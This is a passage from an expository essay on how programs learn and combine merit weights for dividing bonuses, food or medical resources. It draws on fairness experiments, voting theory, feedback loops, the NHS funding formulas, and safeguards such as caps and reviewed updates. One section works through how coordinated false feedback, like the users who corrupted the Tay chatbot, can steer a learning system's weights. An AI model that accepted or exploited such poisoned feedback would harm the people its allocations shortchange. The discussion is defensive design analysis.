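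In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 271 business students at Cornell University and compared the results with the earlier study's representative American sample.

| | American public | Business students |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality left after a lottery | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Inequality left when performance decided | 0.56 | 0.62 |
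| Extra inequality when sharing was costly | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Meritocrats | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| Libertarians | 29.4% | 23.2% |

The gap of 0.07 after a lottery is about a third of the gap between Americans and Norwegians. The students also cared much more about waste than the public did, whose choices it hardly affected. Over 90 percent of the students hoped to become managers. If they do, a bonus program that learns from managers' decisions may learn a view that much of the staff doesn't share. Barr and Miller (2019), in *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance*, note that highly educated Americans accept significantly more inequality than less educated ones, whereas in Norway the difference is in the opposite direction and not significant.

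About 44 percent of the business students fitted none of the three views. Many of these were what Preuss and colleagues call weak meritocrats, who took more from a lucky winner than from a productive one but still let the lucky winner keep something extra. A merit weighting describes them easily, with a large weight on performance and a small one on luck. In about 11 percent of choices, the students took more from the productive winner than from the lucky one. The subtraction that produces the national shares assumes that nobody does this, so those shares may be inaccurate.

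A further problem for a program that learns from real divisions is that people often don't know what caused an inequality. Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2022), in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, found that this uncertainty pulls most meritocrats strongly towards equal shares. Suppose the members of Ana and Ben's cooperative cannot tell whether Ana sold more because of her skill or because of a good spot in the market, so they split the money equally. The program may classify them as egalitarians, although they might have rewarded Ana had they known she was better at selling. According to *Fairness Across the World* (2026), from NHH, the Norwegian business school where several of the researchers work, people with similar ideas about fairness may disagree about redistribution because they believe inequality has different causes. A program should therefore record what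 people believe about a case as well as how they divide the money.

### Three groups and one surplus

People within a culture thus hold different views of merit, and a program that uses a single set of weights has to combine them. Suppose the cooperative now has 100 members, and a lottery gave Ana a better market stall than Ben. Ana brought in 80 percent of their joint sales, but everyone agrees that she would have brought in 60 percent if their stalls had been equally good. They have 9,000 euros to share. The 40 egalitarians in the cooperative would give Ana 4,500 euros, the 25 meritocrats would give her 5,400, and the 35 libertarians would give her 7,200.

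| Method | Ana | Ben | Whose view it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all members' weights | 5,670 | 3,330 | Nobody's |
| The view with the most votes | 4,500 | 4,500 | The egalitarians' |
| The view that beats each of the others in a vote between two | 5,400 | 3,600 | The meritocrats' |
| Separate weights for each group | 4,500, 5,400 or 7,200 | 4,500, 3,600 or 1,800 | Each group's own |

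"Follow the majority" is ambiguous here because no group has more than half the members. A simple vote goes to the largest group. But if members vote on two options at a time and choose the one closer to their own view, the meritocrats win, although they are the smallest group. They beat the egalitarians by 60 to 40 with the libertarians' help, and the libertarians by 65 to 35 with the egalitarians' help.

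Under the simple vote, the result can also change when nobody has changed their mind about the remaining options. If the libertarian option is withdrawn, the libertarians switch to the meritocratic one, which then beats the equal split. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) discusses a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that such oddities are hard to avoid. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one person all the power, and make the choice between two options depend only on how people rank those two. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that building a machine that combines people's views still requires moral philosophy. Its designers make a moral choice when they decide who gets a say, how to measure what people think, and which method to use.

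The methods differ in how they treat members with unusual opinions. Averaging gives everyone some influence. Each member who switches from the egalitarian to the libertarian view raises Ana's share by 27 euros. Under a simple vote, the 60 members outside the largest group have no effect on the result, and if the same people lose every year, their views never affect the shares. In votes between two options, the losing groups still help to decide which of the other views wins. Without the egalitarians, for example, the libertarians would beat the meritocrats by 35 to 25.

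Separate weights respect each group's view of merit only when both claimants belong to the same group. If Ana is a libertarian and Ben an egalitarian, the program still needs a rule for choosing whose weights to use. Two people with Ana's sales record could also receive sums 2,700 euros apart because they belong to different groups. And if the program assigns people to groups by their background instead of asking them, it will often be wrong, since background predicted very little in the onion soup study.

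None of these methods protects a person whom others look down on. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical records, and 10 of the 100 members would give Ben nothing because of his caste, while the other 90 would split the money equally. Ben gets 4,500 euros under a vote and 4,050 under averaging. If 60 members share the prejudice, he gets nothing under a vote and 1,800 euros under averaging. Under averaging, every prejudiced member reduces Ben's share, whereas under voting, prejudice affects it only when enough members share it to win. With separate weights, Ben's share depends on the views of whichever group he belongs to.

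### Why local views might have authority

One argument for following local views is that the people who live with a division need to accept it. Fehr and Wu, in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, review evidence that workers who consider their pay unfair are more likely to quit or stop cooperating, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Members might leave the cooperative if its program used a standard that none of them recognised. This is a good practical reason to know what people think, but it is weaker as a moral argument, because people can accept an unjust division out of habit or because they have no alternative.

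Self-government provides a better moral argument. The surplus belongs to the members, and they may divide it in a way an outsider considers unwise, just as they may spend it unwisely. A software firm in another country has no obvious right to overrule them. But this argument supports weights that people have adopted more than weights that a program has inferred from their behavior. The players who left onions on a counter for another chef had not agreed to a rule for dividing income. A program could partly address this problem by showing members the inferred weights and asking them to approve or change them. The argument also requires that everyone affected by the division can take part in the decision, which is often untrue where custom ranks some people below others.

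A third reason to follow a culture's view of merit is doubt about universal standards. Aristotle's contemporaries disagreed about whether merit meant freedom, wealth, birth or excellence, and philosophers still have not settled the question. A designer who is unsure whether Norwegians or Chinese are right about lottery winnings might reasonably leave the decision to the people concerned. However, long disagreement does not prove that there is no right answer, and doubt about lottery winnings does not justify doubt about whether caste should determine merit.

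### Why they might not

What people prefer is a different question from what is just, even if their preferences are sometimes evidence about justice. Someone who says that Ben deserves more is making a claim about justice, so a poll in which most people disagreed would not refute her.

The difference matters most where custom ranks people by caste, sex or birth. Huang and Mo (2023), in *Meritocracy as a WEIRD Phenomenon*, report that people in many non-Western countries often consider gender, racial and religious hierarchies fair. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) European and American employers, too, openly paid women less for the same work well into the twentieth century, and a program that learned merit weights from their payrolls would have scored women lower because of their sex.

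Such customs are also weaker evidence of what people would freely think than they may appear. Fehr and Wu criticise the common practice of treating the three fairness views as fixed facts about people, because institutions help shape what people consider fair. If landlords have run a region's schools and courts for generations, it is unsurprising that tenants say landlords deserve more.

A relativist holds that standards of justice are valid only relative to a culture. The relativist's best reply to the caste objection is that a culture includes laws, ideals and dissenters as well as prevailing habits. A custom may conflict with these or rest on false beliefs about what people of low status can do. India's constitution has prohibited discrimination by caste since 1950, so a program that learned caste weights from a village's behaviour would represent Indian culture poorly. On this view, the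 program's method of learning is too crude, and a better method would also take account of the custom's critics.

This reply works for many real customs, but it gives the relativist no grounds to criticize a consistent caste system that everyone accepts, including those at the bottom. Relativism also implies that reformers, who usually start as a small minority opposed to their society's ideals as well as its habits, are mistaken until those ideals change. It does not even establish that outsiders should leave a culture alone, because an outsider whose own culture values intervention would be right, by that culture's standards, to intervene.

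Universalists, who think that at least some standards apply everywhere, can be accused of imposing one culture's opinions on the rest. The best answer is that a universal principle can require different weights in different places. Aristotle's flute argument, for example, would give more weight to hours in a cooperative that works like a workplace and to money in one that works like an investment. Some apparent disagreement about principles may also be disagreement about facts. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) summarises a comment article by Cappelen and Tungodden, who argue that people can agree that effort should matter more than luck and still disagree strongly about how much inequality to accept.

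Universalists still have to say which standards are universal, and the experiments show how easily they could choose the wrong ones. Programmers in Oslo might think it obvious that nobody deserves to keep a lottery win while the other worker gets nothing, but many people in China and India would disagree. Universalists also cannot cite worldwide agreement as proof, because they deny that popularity settles what is just. Their position is therefore strongest for a short list of prohibitions, such as a ban on ranking by caste, and weakest for exact weights.

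### Views after reflection, and views within rights

Two common approaches give local views partial authority. The first counts people's views only after they have thought them through. The cooperative's program could tell members that a lottery decided who got the better stall, ask how they would divide the money if they did not know which stall would be theirs, and repeat the question a month later. It could also point out apparent inconsistencies, such as taking more from a productive winner than from a lucky one, and let the person explain or reconsider. This would probably correct many factual mistakes, including those that make meritocrats look like egalitarians.

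Reflection might not remove prejudice, since people can reflect on a caste system for a lifetime and still support it. Designers might be tempted to keep asking members until they get answers they like, which would make the weights the designers' own. For reflection to give the members' views authority, the designers have to set the procedure beforehand and accept the result.

The second way is to let local views decide only within limits set by certain rights. Caste and sex would have zero weight whatever the members thought, everyone affected by the division would have a say, and the members would settle the rest. A cooperative in Bergen could then share out a lottery win and one in Shanghai could let the winner keep it, but neither could pay Ben less because of his birth.

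Baum and Slavkovik discuss a related idea from the economist Amartya Sen, that individuals should decide some matters without any collective procedure. In their example, a phone may block nude images because its owner objects to nudity, whatever other users think. The idea covers less when a machine divides a common good, because every euro for Ana is a euro less for Ben. It might let Ben decide whether the program may use information about his father's care, but not how large his own share should be. Sen also proved that respecting such individual decisions can conflict with other reasonable conditions, so adding rights does not solve the problems of combining views.

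Rights still need a justification that does not simply assume the designers' culture, and borderline cases such as age are difficult. Many societies give older people a larger share out of respect. Nobody chooses their age, just as nobody chooses their caste or sex, but most people grow old and can expect their turn. The American lung score favours patients under 18, and participants in the kidney survey strongly favoured the young. A ban on every unchosen feature would rule out all these preferences, along with much of the reward for talent.

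Limiting local views by rights seems the most defensible arrangement for a machine that divides ordinary bonuses and surpluses. It excludes the customs that are hardest to justify and lets the members decide the questions on which outsiders have the least claim to know better. Reflection can then improve their answers. A committed relativist will object that the rights are an imposition. They are, but a person ranked last by a caste weight would see that weight as an imposition too.

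### The same test for predefined weights

A programmer who sets the weight for hours at 0.7 also follows some culture's view of merit, perhaps without noticing, so fixing the weights in advance does not avoid these problems. For any weighting, predefined or learned, it makes sense to ask whose view it expresses, what gives those people the right to decide for the people it affects, and whether it respects the rights of the people affected.

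The American lung score does fairly well on the second point, at least in the United States, where patients and the public had a say in its weights within limits set by American law. If a hospital in another country adopted the same program, its patients would be scored using weights they had no say in. The kidney scores have no such authority anywhere, because they came from 289 survey participants who represented only themselves.

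If weights come from a general survey, designers should also check that the respondents had the right comparison in mind. Fehr and Wu cite evidence that people consider inequality among their own coworkers considerably more unfair than inequality in society. Weights from a national survey could therefore allow too much inequality in a small cooperative's bonuses, even if every member of the cooperative had answered the survey.

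Designers who publish their weights can at least defend them with arguments that people elsewhere can examine and reject. But they can't remain neutral by letting each customer set the weights. A firm that tries this will eventually get an order from a village council that wants caste to count toward merit. The firm must then either help enforce the caste ranking or overrule the council. It can refuse the order on the ground that people in the lowest caste have rights that the council cannot vote away.

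## How learned weights change through noise, feedback and manipulation

Even if the members of a cooperative have the right to set their own merit weights, a program has to infer those weights from what the members say and do. When their feedback changes, they may have changed their minds about merit, but they may also have been tired, grown used to the program's divisions, or agreed to skew their feedback in somebody's favour. The update rule described earlier moves the weights a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest feedback, whatever the reason for the change.

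### How often people change their answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features: child dependants, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, obesity, the risk of rejecting the organ, weekly working hours after the transplant, drinking before diagnosis, and past violent crimes. The last two come closest to merit because they concern what the patient has done.

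Participants attended up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and made 60 choices in each. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time so that participants would not remember the pairs.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The maximum possible is 50 percent, because a participant's usual answer is the one they gave at least half the time. People wavered least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They wavered more when they found a pair difficult, took more features into account or thought for longer. Keswani and colleagues infer that the changes are not just random noise. But a small random influence can change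 the answer of someone who finds two patients nearly equal, so difficult pairs would produce more reversals even if every reversal were random.

The researchers also estimated each person's weights separately for each session by fitting a model to that session's answers. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Some disagreement would appear even if a person's weights never changed, because 60 answers are not many for estimating eight weights, but that would not explain why the disagreement grew with time.

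Of the participants, 147 were relatively steady in both their answers and their models, and 153 were unsteady in both. Programs predicted the unsteady group's choices less well. Programs that learned from one person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one. A small language model that learned from everyone's answers together had a gap of 5 points, but it made more mistakes about every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because a program that always gives the same prediction for a question will be wrong at least once about someone who answers it in two ways. For the unsteady group, programs trained on a single session also became less accurate as later questions came in, significantly so for three of the four sessions tested.

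All this happened within about two weeks. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) covers a longer gap, with experts rescoring some proposals after about three months. Only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the exact figure means little.

### A change of mind or noise

Keswani and colleagues think that a program should follow legitimate changes, such as those from reflection or adopting new values, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those from fatigue or wandering attention. The two are hard to tell apart. In their study, the participants with steady answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about after seeing so many cases, or they may have grown tired of reading eight features and looked only at the one they considered most important.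 Their later answers are the better guide to their views if the first explanation is right, and their earlier answers are if the second is, but the choices could be identical in both cases. A merit program has the same problem when a member who used to treat money as a factor stops doing so.

Many technical methods assume in advance one explanation for why a person's answers change. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate how likely each answer is to have flipped and adjust the training accordingly. Other methods give the latest answers the most weight. The first approach may discount the answers of a person who has sincerely changed their mind, and the second will give the most weight to answers from someone who is having a bad day.

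Asking people for their reasons can help them reconsider which features matter. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States about kidney allocation. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while discussing it. Two reconsidered dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that working hours after the transplant should not matter, then started using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

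These changes look legitimate because each person gave a reason for the new view. Someone who saw only a log of choices would have seen the last person begin to favour patients who could work more, and might have concluded that this person believed productive people deserve kidneys. But twenty interviews cannot show how common such changes are, and the questions may have caused some of them, since people who have to give a reason may settle on whichever view is easiest to defend.

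How long a change in someone's answers lasts is another clue to its cause. Someone who has changed their mind should keep giving the new answer, whereas tiredness comes and goes. A program could therefore wait to see whether a change lasts before moving the weights very far. However, changes caused by a careless habit or a campaign on somebody's behalf can also last.

### Noise that does not average out

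*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that arbitrary changes will cancel out if enough people give feedback. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains language models on people's ratings of their answers. In one set of ratings, the same person scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no real view and answers only because someone asked. They examined 44 cases in which a person had rated identical material at least 15 points apart, and judged 25 of them to be non-attitudes. They classified another 14 as opinions formed on the spot, and only one as a real but unsettled preference.

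In a second set, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. The inconsistent ratings were therefore skewed lower, and collecting more of the same ratings would not remove the skew. But it is not obvious that designers should leave these raters out, because they may also hold more lenient views, which a program would lose by ignoring them.

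A merit program could go wrong in a similar way. If members who have no opinion about standing tend to say that a division is fine, the program will count their indifference as support for standing's current weight. Repeating some questions would identify many of these members, but not someone who always counts housework as "work" when the others do not, because that person's answers are consistent.

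### Feedback loops

A program's divisions can also change the people it learns from. In the food example, where ten neighbours' votes measure each member's standing, this might happen as follows:

1. The program gives Ben more food than he can eat.
2. He invites the neighbours to dinner, and two who voted for Chloe switch their votes to him.
3. The program records his higher standing and gives him a larger share.
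4. The neighbours get used to seeing Ben with a lot of food and stop objecting to divisions that favour him.
5. The program takes this as approval and raises the weight on standing, so each vote is now worth more food.

The first three steps can happen even if the weights are fixed. The two extra votes bring Ben 2 kg when standing has a weight of 0.1, but they would bring him 12 kg at a weight of 0.6, so the last two steps increase the effect of the first three. Some loops correct themselves. If the program measured how much food Chloe's family lacked, a smaller share would raise her need score, and her next share would grow.

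Some evidence supports both parts of the loop. In the Tetris experiment described earlier, weaker players seemed to score less per turn when the program gave them fewer turns. As for what people regard as normal, *Income Inequality Influences Perceptions of Legitimate Income Differences* (2017) reports three experiments in which personal experience of inequality, or information about its level in the country, affected which income differences people considered legitimate. *Common Actions Normalize Inequality in Third-party Morality* reports that people judge the same difference in payoffs less harshly when it results from common rather than rare behaviour. These experiments did not involve a program that learns from the people it influences, so the complete loop is still an inference.

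How far a program's offers shift people's views could depend on how quickly the program learns from them. Suppose Ana and Ben's program starts by counting only hours and offers Ana 6,000 of the 9,000 euros, while the members think 5,400 would be right. Each year the program moves a tenth of the way towards the members' view, but the members also get used to its offers and move a tenth of the way towards them. The two eventually meet at 5,700 euros. If the program moves only a hundredth of the way each year, they meet at about 5,945, because the members' view changes faster than the program's offer. If the weights are fixed, the members' view eventually reaches 6,000.

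In all three versions, the program ends up matching what the members say they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that satisfying people's expressed preferences cannot show whether a system respected their views or shaped them. A record of what the cooperative's members thought before they first saw the program's offers would help to tell the difference.

### A loop in health funding

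The formulas that England's National Health Service uses to divide money among local areas are a documented case of learned weights, although they concern need rather than merit. Barr, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for unmet need in equitable healthcare resource allocation*, explain that the weights come from records of past care. A statistical model predicts the cost of each person's care from features such as age and earlier diagnoses, and these predicted costs are used as a measure of need.

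This method underestimates unmet need because people who get no care cost nothing. Suppose diabetics tend to get less treatment than they need. The formula will then give diabetes too little weight, and areas with many diabetics will get too little money to treat them. When researchers next fit the weights, diabetes will again look cheap to treat in the records. Barr and colleagues warn that the formulas could reinforce unmet need in this way.

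Planners have worried about this for years. *Give and take*, from HFMA, an association for health finance staff, describes a revised formula that would have moved money from the deprived north of England to the more affluent south. NHS England, which was in charge of the budget, feared that the formula might reinforce inequities because it did not account for unmet needs, so it instead gave every area a 2.3 percent increase for the first year.

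NHS England (2025) sets out several corrections in its current formulas. For example, the model accounts for how far people live from a hospital, but the formula then treats every area as if it were an average distance away, so an area doesn't lose money because care is hard to reach. The formula also distributes 10.2 percent of the main local budget according to avoidable deaths. The formula's advisory committee could not find evidence for any particular percentage, so the figure is a judgement.

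The formula's designers also corrected the weights for some ethnic minorities. Members of these groups use less care than the model would otherwise predict, so their weights were negative. The designers took the lower use as a sign of unmet need and set the negative weights to zero. Lower need would also explain the records, so the designers had to rely on something other than the records to choose between the two explanations.

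How much the loop adds to unmet need remains uncertain. Barr and colleagues developed four further corrections, but these do not agree well with one another. The loop is at least slow. The current weights for general hospital care come from 2018/19 costs, and NHS England has not changed them since the 2022/23 budget. Critics therefore have years to object between updates, whereas a program that updates after every division could repeat the loop many times in a year.

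Independent information may weaken a feedback loop without stopping it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that decides where to send police from records of the crime that patrols discover. Patrols discover crime where the software sends them, so it keeps sending them back to the same areas regardless of the true crime rates. Including crimes reported by residents reduced this effect in the model but did not remove it unless the designers also adjusted the data that went into the software. This suggests that occasional outside assessments of neglected members may not be enough to stop a similar loop in a merit program.

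### Manipulation

People may also change the weights on purpose. Suppose the food program starts with weights of 0.7 for work, 0.2 for need and 0.1 for standing. Ben is popular, and his friends make sure the feedback always points to weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the shares change as follows.

| Updates | Weights (work, need, standing) | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
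| 0 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 47.0 kg | 32.0 kg | 21.0 kg |
| 1 | 0.65, 0.20, 0.15 | 44.5 kg | 34.0 kg | 21.5 kg |
| 3 | 0.56, 0.20, 0.24 | 40.2 kg | 37.4 kg | 22.4 kg |
| 4 | 0.53, 0.20, 0.27 | 38.4 kg | 38.9 kg | 22.7 kg |
| 10 | 0.37, 0.20, 0.43 | 30.7 kg | 45.0 kg | 24.3 kg |

Ben overtakes Ana after four updates, although work still has almost twice the weight of standing and nobody's record has changed. If the pressure continues, his share will approach 52 kg. Even if everyone else keeps supporting the original weights, Ben will still get a larger share than Ana in the long run if his friends provide more than a third of the feedback.

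Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If two members want a weight of 0.1 on standing and a third wants 0.3, the average of their honest answers is about 0.17, but the third member can raise it to 0.3 by asking for 0.7. The median, or middle answer, would stay at 0.1 even if he exaggerated, though it would also ignore how strongly he disagreed.

Ben's friends might sincerely believe that standing should count for more, and trying to persuade other members would be ordinary politics. They would be manipulating the program if they reported a view they do not hold to get him more food. The program receives the same numbers in both cases. It could check for warning signs, such as several people sending identical feedback within minutes, but sincere members who have just left a meeting together might do that too.

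Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known case of users corrupting a system meant to learn from them. It was supposed to get better at casual conversation by talking to people. Some users set out to make it offensive, and it was soon posting racist messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that let users make Tay repeat their words, so those messages do not show that it had learned anything. The case is better evidence of how quickly hostile users can organise. These users did it for amusement, and people who want a larger share of food or money have a stronger motive to manipulate a system that distributes it.

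### The same claim at a different time

When the weights change, for whatever reason, people with the same claim may be treated differently because they applied at different times. Suppose the food program also awards a place on a course, and Ana wins it over Ben before the first update. After the fourth update, two other people apply with the same records as Ana and Ben, and the one with Ben's record wins. The loser has as strong a claim as Ana had, but she applied a month later. Equals have received unequal shares, which Aristotle lists among the causes of quarrels. The meritocratic fairness condition described earlier would not prevent this, because it applies only to people within the same round and takes the definition of merit as given.

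A change in treatment can be justified. If the members reconsidered and decided that standing deserved more weight, they can explain this to the later applicant, much as a government can explain why a new law applies to her and not to Ana. If the old weights were a mistake, Ben has the stronger complaint, because he lost under them. But if the weights changed because of noise or manipulation, nobody can give the later applicant a good reason for her result.

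Fixed weights raise the same issue whenever people revise them. Lung patients in the United States got different scores before and after the May 2026 revision, even if their condition was the same. That change had a public date and applied to everyone on the list at once. Weights that change slightly after every decision have no such date. They also encourage strategic timing, since an applicant who notices that the weight on standing is rising may wait to apply until it rises further. Updating the weights only between rounds would treat everyone in the same round alike, but people in different rounds could still be treated differently.

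### When slower learning helps

An obvious response to all these problems is to lower the learning rate, and the next table shows the effects. The second column gives the typical random error in the weights as a percentage of the typical error in a single piece of feedback, assuming independent, unbiased errors. The last column shows the results of repeating the manipulation of the food program at different learning rates.

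| Learning rate | Random error that remains | Updates to get halfway to a new view | Updates until Ben overtakes Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 7 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 7% | 69 | 41 |

Slow learning reduces the effect of random errors. If the members' yearly judgements typically stray 300 euros from their settled view, the program's offers will stray about 173 euros at a learning rate of 0.5 but only 69 at a rate of 0.1. However, the program also responds more slowly when the members' views really change.

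The way a program chooses its questions can also slow its adjustment to a change in a person's views. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated two types of program that use a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. When there were few features, one type recovered well after the simulated person's view changed. When there were many features and the change was drastic, neither type did better than a program that asked questions at random, and sometimes they did worse, because they relied on outdated answers.

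Slow learning also helps against a short attack if somebody notices it. After four pieces of false feedback at a rate of 0.01, Ana would still get 46 kg, and the members could discard the feedback before it did much harm. If nobody stops the attack, a lower rate only delays the result. Ben overtakes Ana after 41 updates instead of four and still ends up with almost 52 kg. The one-third threshold also stays the same, because the weights eventually settle around the average of the feedback at any learning rate.

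Slow learning can even make things worse when people get used to what they see, as it did when the members came to accept an offer of 5,945 euros. Gradual changes are also easier to miss. At a rate of 0.1, the first piece of false feedback reduces Ana's food by 2.5 kg, and she will probably ask why. At a rate of 0.01, she loses 250 grams and is less likely to notice.

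## Combining fixed limits with learned weights

A lower learning rate delays a bad change in the merit weights but does not prevent it. Designers can rule out the worst changes by fixing some parts of the weighting in advance and letting the program learn only within them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on such hybrids, describes the aim as keeping the transparency of explicit rules along with the adaptability of learning. For a merit weighting, the procedure could be:

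1. People choose which features may count. Everything else has a weight of exactly zero, which the program cannot change.
2. They set a minimum share for everybody and a range for each weight.
3. The program learns from feedback. If its new weights fall outside the ranges, it replaces them with the nearest permitted weights.
4. It logs each change, including who gave the feedback, the weights before and after, and whether a limit altered the result.
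5. It keeps using the old weights until people have reviewed a batch of changes and released it.

### A cap in the food example

Suppose the cooperative requires the weight on work to be between 0.4 and 0.8, the weight on need between 0.1 and 0.4, and the weight on standing at most 0.2. Ben's friends have pushed the learned weights to 0.2 for work, 0.2 for need and 0.6 for standing, so standing is 0.4 over its cap. Splitting that excess equally between work and need gives the nearest permitted weights, which are 0.4 for work, 0.4 for need and 0.2 for standing.

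| Weights (work, need, standing) | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 47 kg | 32 kg | 21 kg |
| Learned, without limits: 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 22 kg | 52 kg | 26 kg |
| Learned, with limits: 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 34 kg | 34 kg | 32 kg |

The cap reduces Ben's gain from 20 kg to 2 kg, so his friends help him very little. But Ana still loses 13 kg, most of it to Chloe, although nobody asked for need to count more. If the cooperative instead returned all the excess to work, the weights would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the shares would be 42, 36 and 22 kg. The designers therefore have to decide both how high to set the cap and where the excess goes.

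The cap also leaves Ana and Ben with the same merit, because work now weighs only twice as much as standing. They would therefore tie for a place on a course, but raising the minimum weight for work to 0.45 would keep Ana ahead.

Designers can find such problems before anyone uses the program. Each share is a weighted sum, so its highest and lowest values occur at the edges of the weights' permitted ranges. With the current records, Ana will always get between 34 and 52 kg, Ben between 26 and 37, and Chloe between 16 and 32. Without ranges, Ana could get anything from 10 to 60 kg. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends formal methods, which check mathematically that a program obeys its constraints, but a spreadsheet is enough for three weights. The check does not cover changes in the records, though, and each vote that Ben wins at the cap still brings him 2 kg.

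### Minimum shares

A minimum share protects people who would otherwise receive too little even when the weights are within their ranges. If the minimum is 20 kg, Chloe's worst result rises from 16 to 20 kg, and Ana and Ben together give up the 4 kg she gains.

A minimum works best when it concerns something the program can count. In the Tetris experiment, Claure and colleagues guaranteed each player a quarter of the turns by dividing the game into blocks of four. Each player got one turn per block, and the program chose who got the other two. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues prove in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2019) that such a guarantee can hold throughout, whatever learning method the program uses.

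Guaranteeing people a level of benefit is harder, because the program first has to learn what benefits them. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that chooses among projects and guarantees each person a fraction of the most they could get. These guarantees are always compatible if the fractions add up to no more than 1, but larger fractions may conflict. If Ana benefits only from one project and Ben only from another, the program cannot guarantee both of them more than half. Even when the guarantees are compatible, people may get less than they were promised while the program is still learning. Manupriya and colleagues' method makes the average shortfall shrink towards zero, but they prove that no method can avoid shortfalls in every case. A cooperative that wants to protect Chloe from the first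 day should therefore promise her an amount of food in kilograms rather than a level of benefit.

### Limits and penalties

A limit must be something the program cannot trade away. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) have a program maximise its usual measure of success while satisfying a rule written in deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and prohibitions.

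Woodgate and colleagues use a weaker method. Their simulated agents gather berries, and each gains 0.4 in reward for improving the position of the worst-off agent and loses 0.4 for passing up a chance to do so. The worst-off agents did better than in a simulation without this rule, but a large enough reward for something else could outweigh the penalty.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses a Pac-Man program in which one part learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts and another learned to score points. A single setting determines which part has more influence. Turning it toward the first makes Pac-Man spare the ghosts, and turning it toward the second earns more points. A cooperative that wants to exclude family name from its merit weighting needs a firmer limit than an adjustable setting like this one.

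### Reviewed updates

Releasing changes in batches makes gradual changes easier to notice. At a learning rate of 0.01, Ana would hardly notice the effect of each piece of false feedback, but a review after 20 pieces would show her losing about 4.5 kg. The reviewers could recalculate the past month's divisions with the proposed weights, see who gains and loses, and check the log to find out whose feedback caused the change. They should also see what the program would have learned without the limits. A proposed weight of 0.6 on standing suggests either a campaign or a serious disagreement with the cap, and reviewers would miss both if the log showed only 0.2.

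Medical regulators already use a similar arrangement. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers of AI medical software in the United States can submit planned changes in advance. The regulator can then authorise a device and its future modifications together, according to the National Law Review. Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan should contain the modifications, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

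The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but under *Recital 128*, changes from continued learning do not count as one if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. A merit program with published ranges could work similarly. Reviewing the ranges once would be less work than reviewing every possible set of weights, but people would still need to check whether the program was learning from honest feedback.

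### Learned values as tie-breakers

Designers can restrict learning further by using learned weights only to choose among outcomes that are already acceptable under fixed criteria. For example, Freedman and colleagues' kidney program used survey scores only to choose among solutions that helped the same number of patients.

Exact ties are common when a program counts patients but rare when it divides food by mass, so the cooperative would need a broader definition of an acceptable outcome. Suppose it has ten identical parcels and accepts any division that gives each member between two and five. Of the 12 such divisions, the program picks the one closest to the shares calculated from its learned weights. Under the starting weights, Ana gets five parcels, Ben three and Chloe two. If Ben's friends push the weights to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, Ana gets two, Ben five and Chloe three. Everyone still gets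 at least two parcels, but learning can reduce Ana's share by more than half. Limiting each weight to a range would protect her better in this case.

Some programs apply the strict priority rule to moral values, so that lower-ranked values only settle ties. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the relative importance of two considerations can depend on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but a promise may matter more than a small benefit to a child. A ranking of merit features has the same weakness. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) allows moral theories to share a rank, but then some other mechanism has to choose between them.

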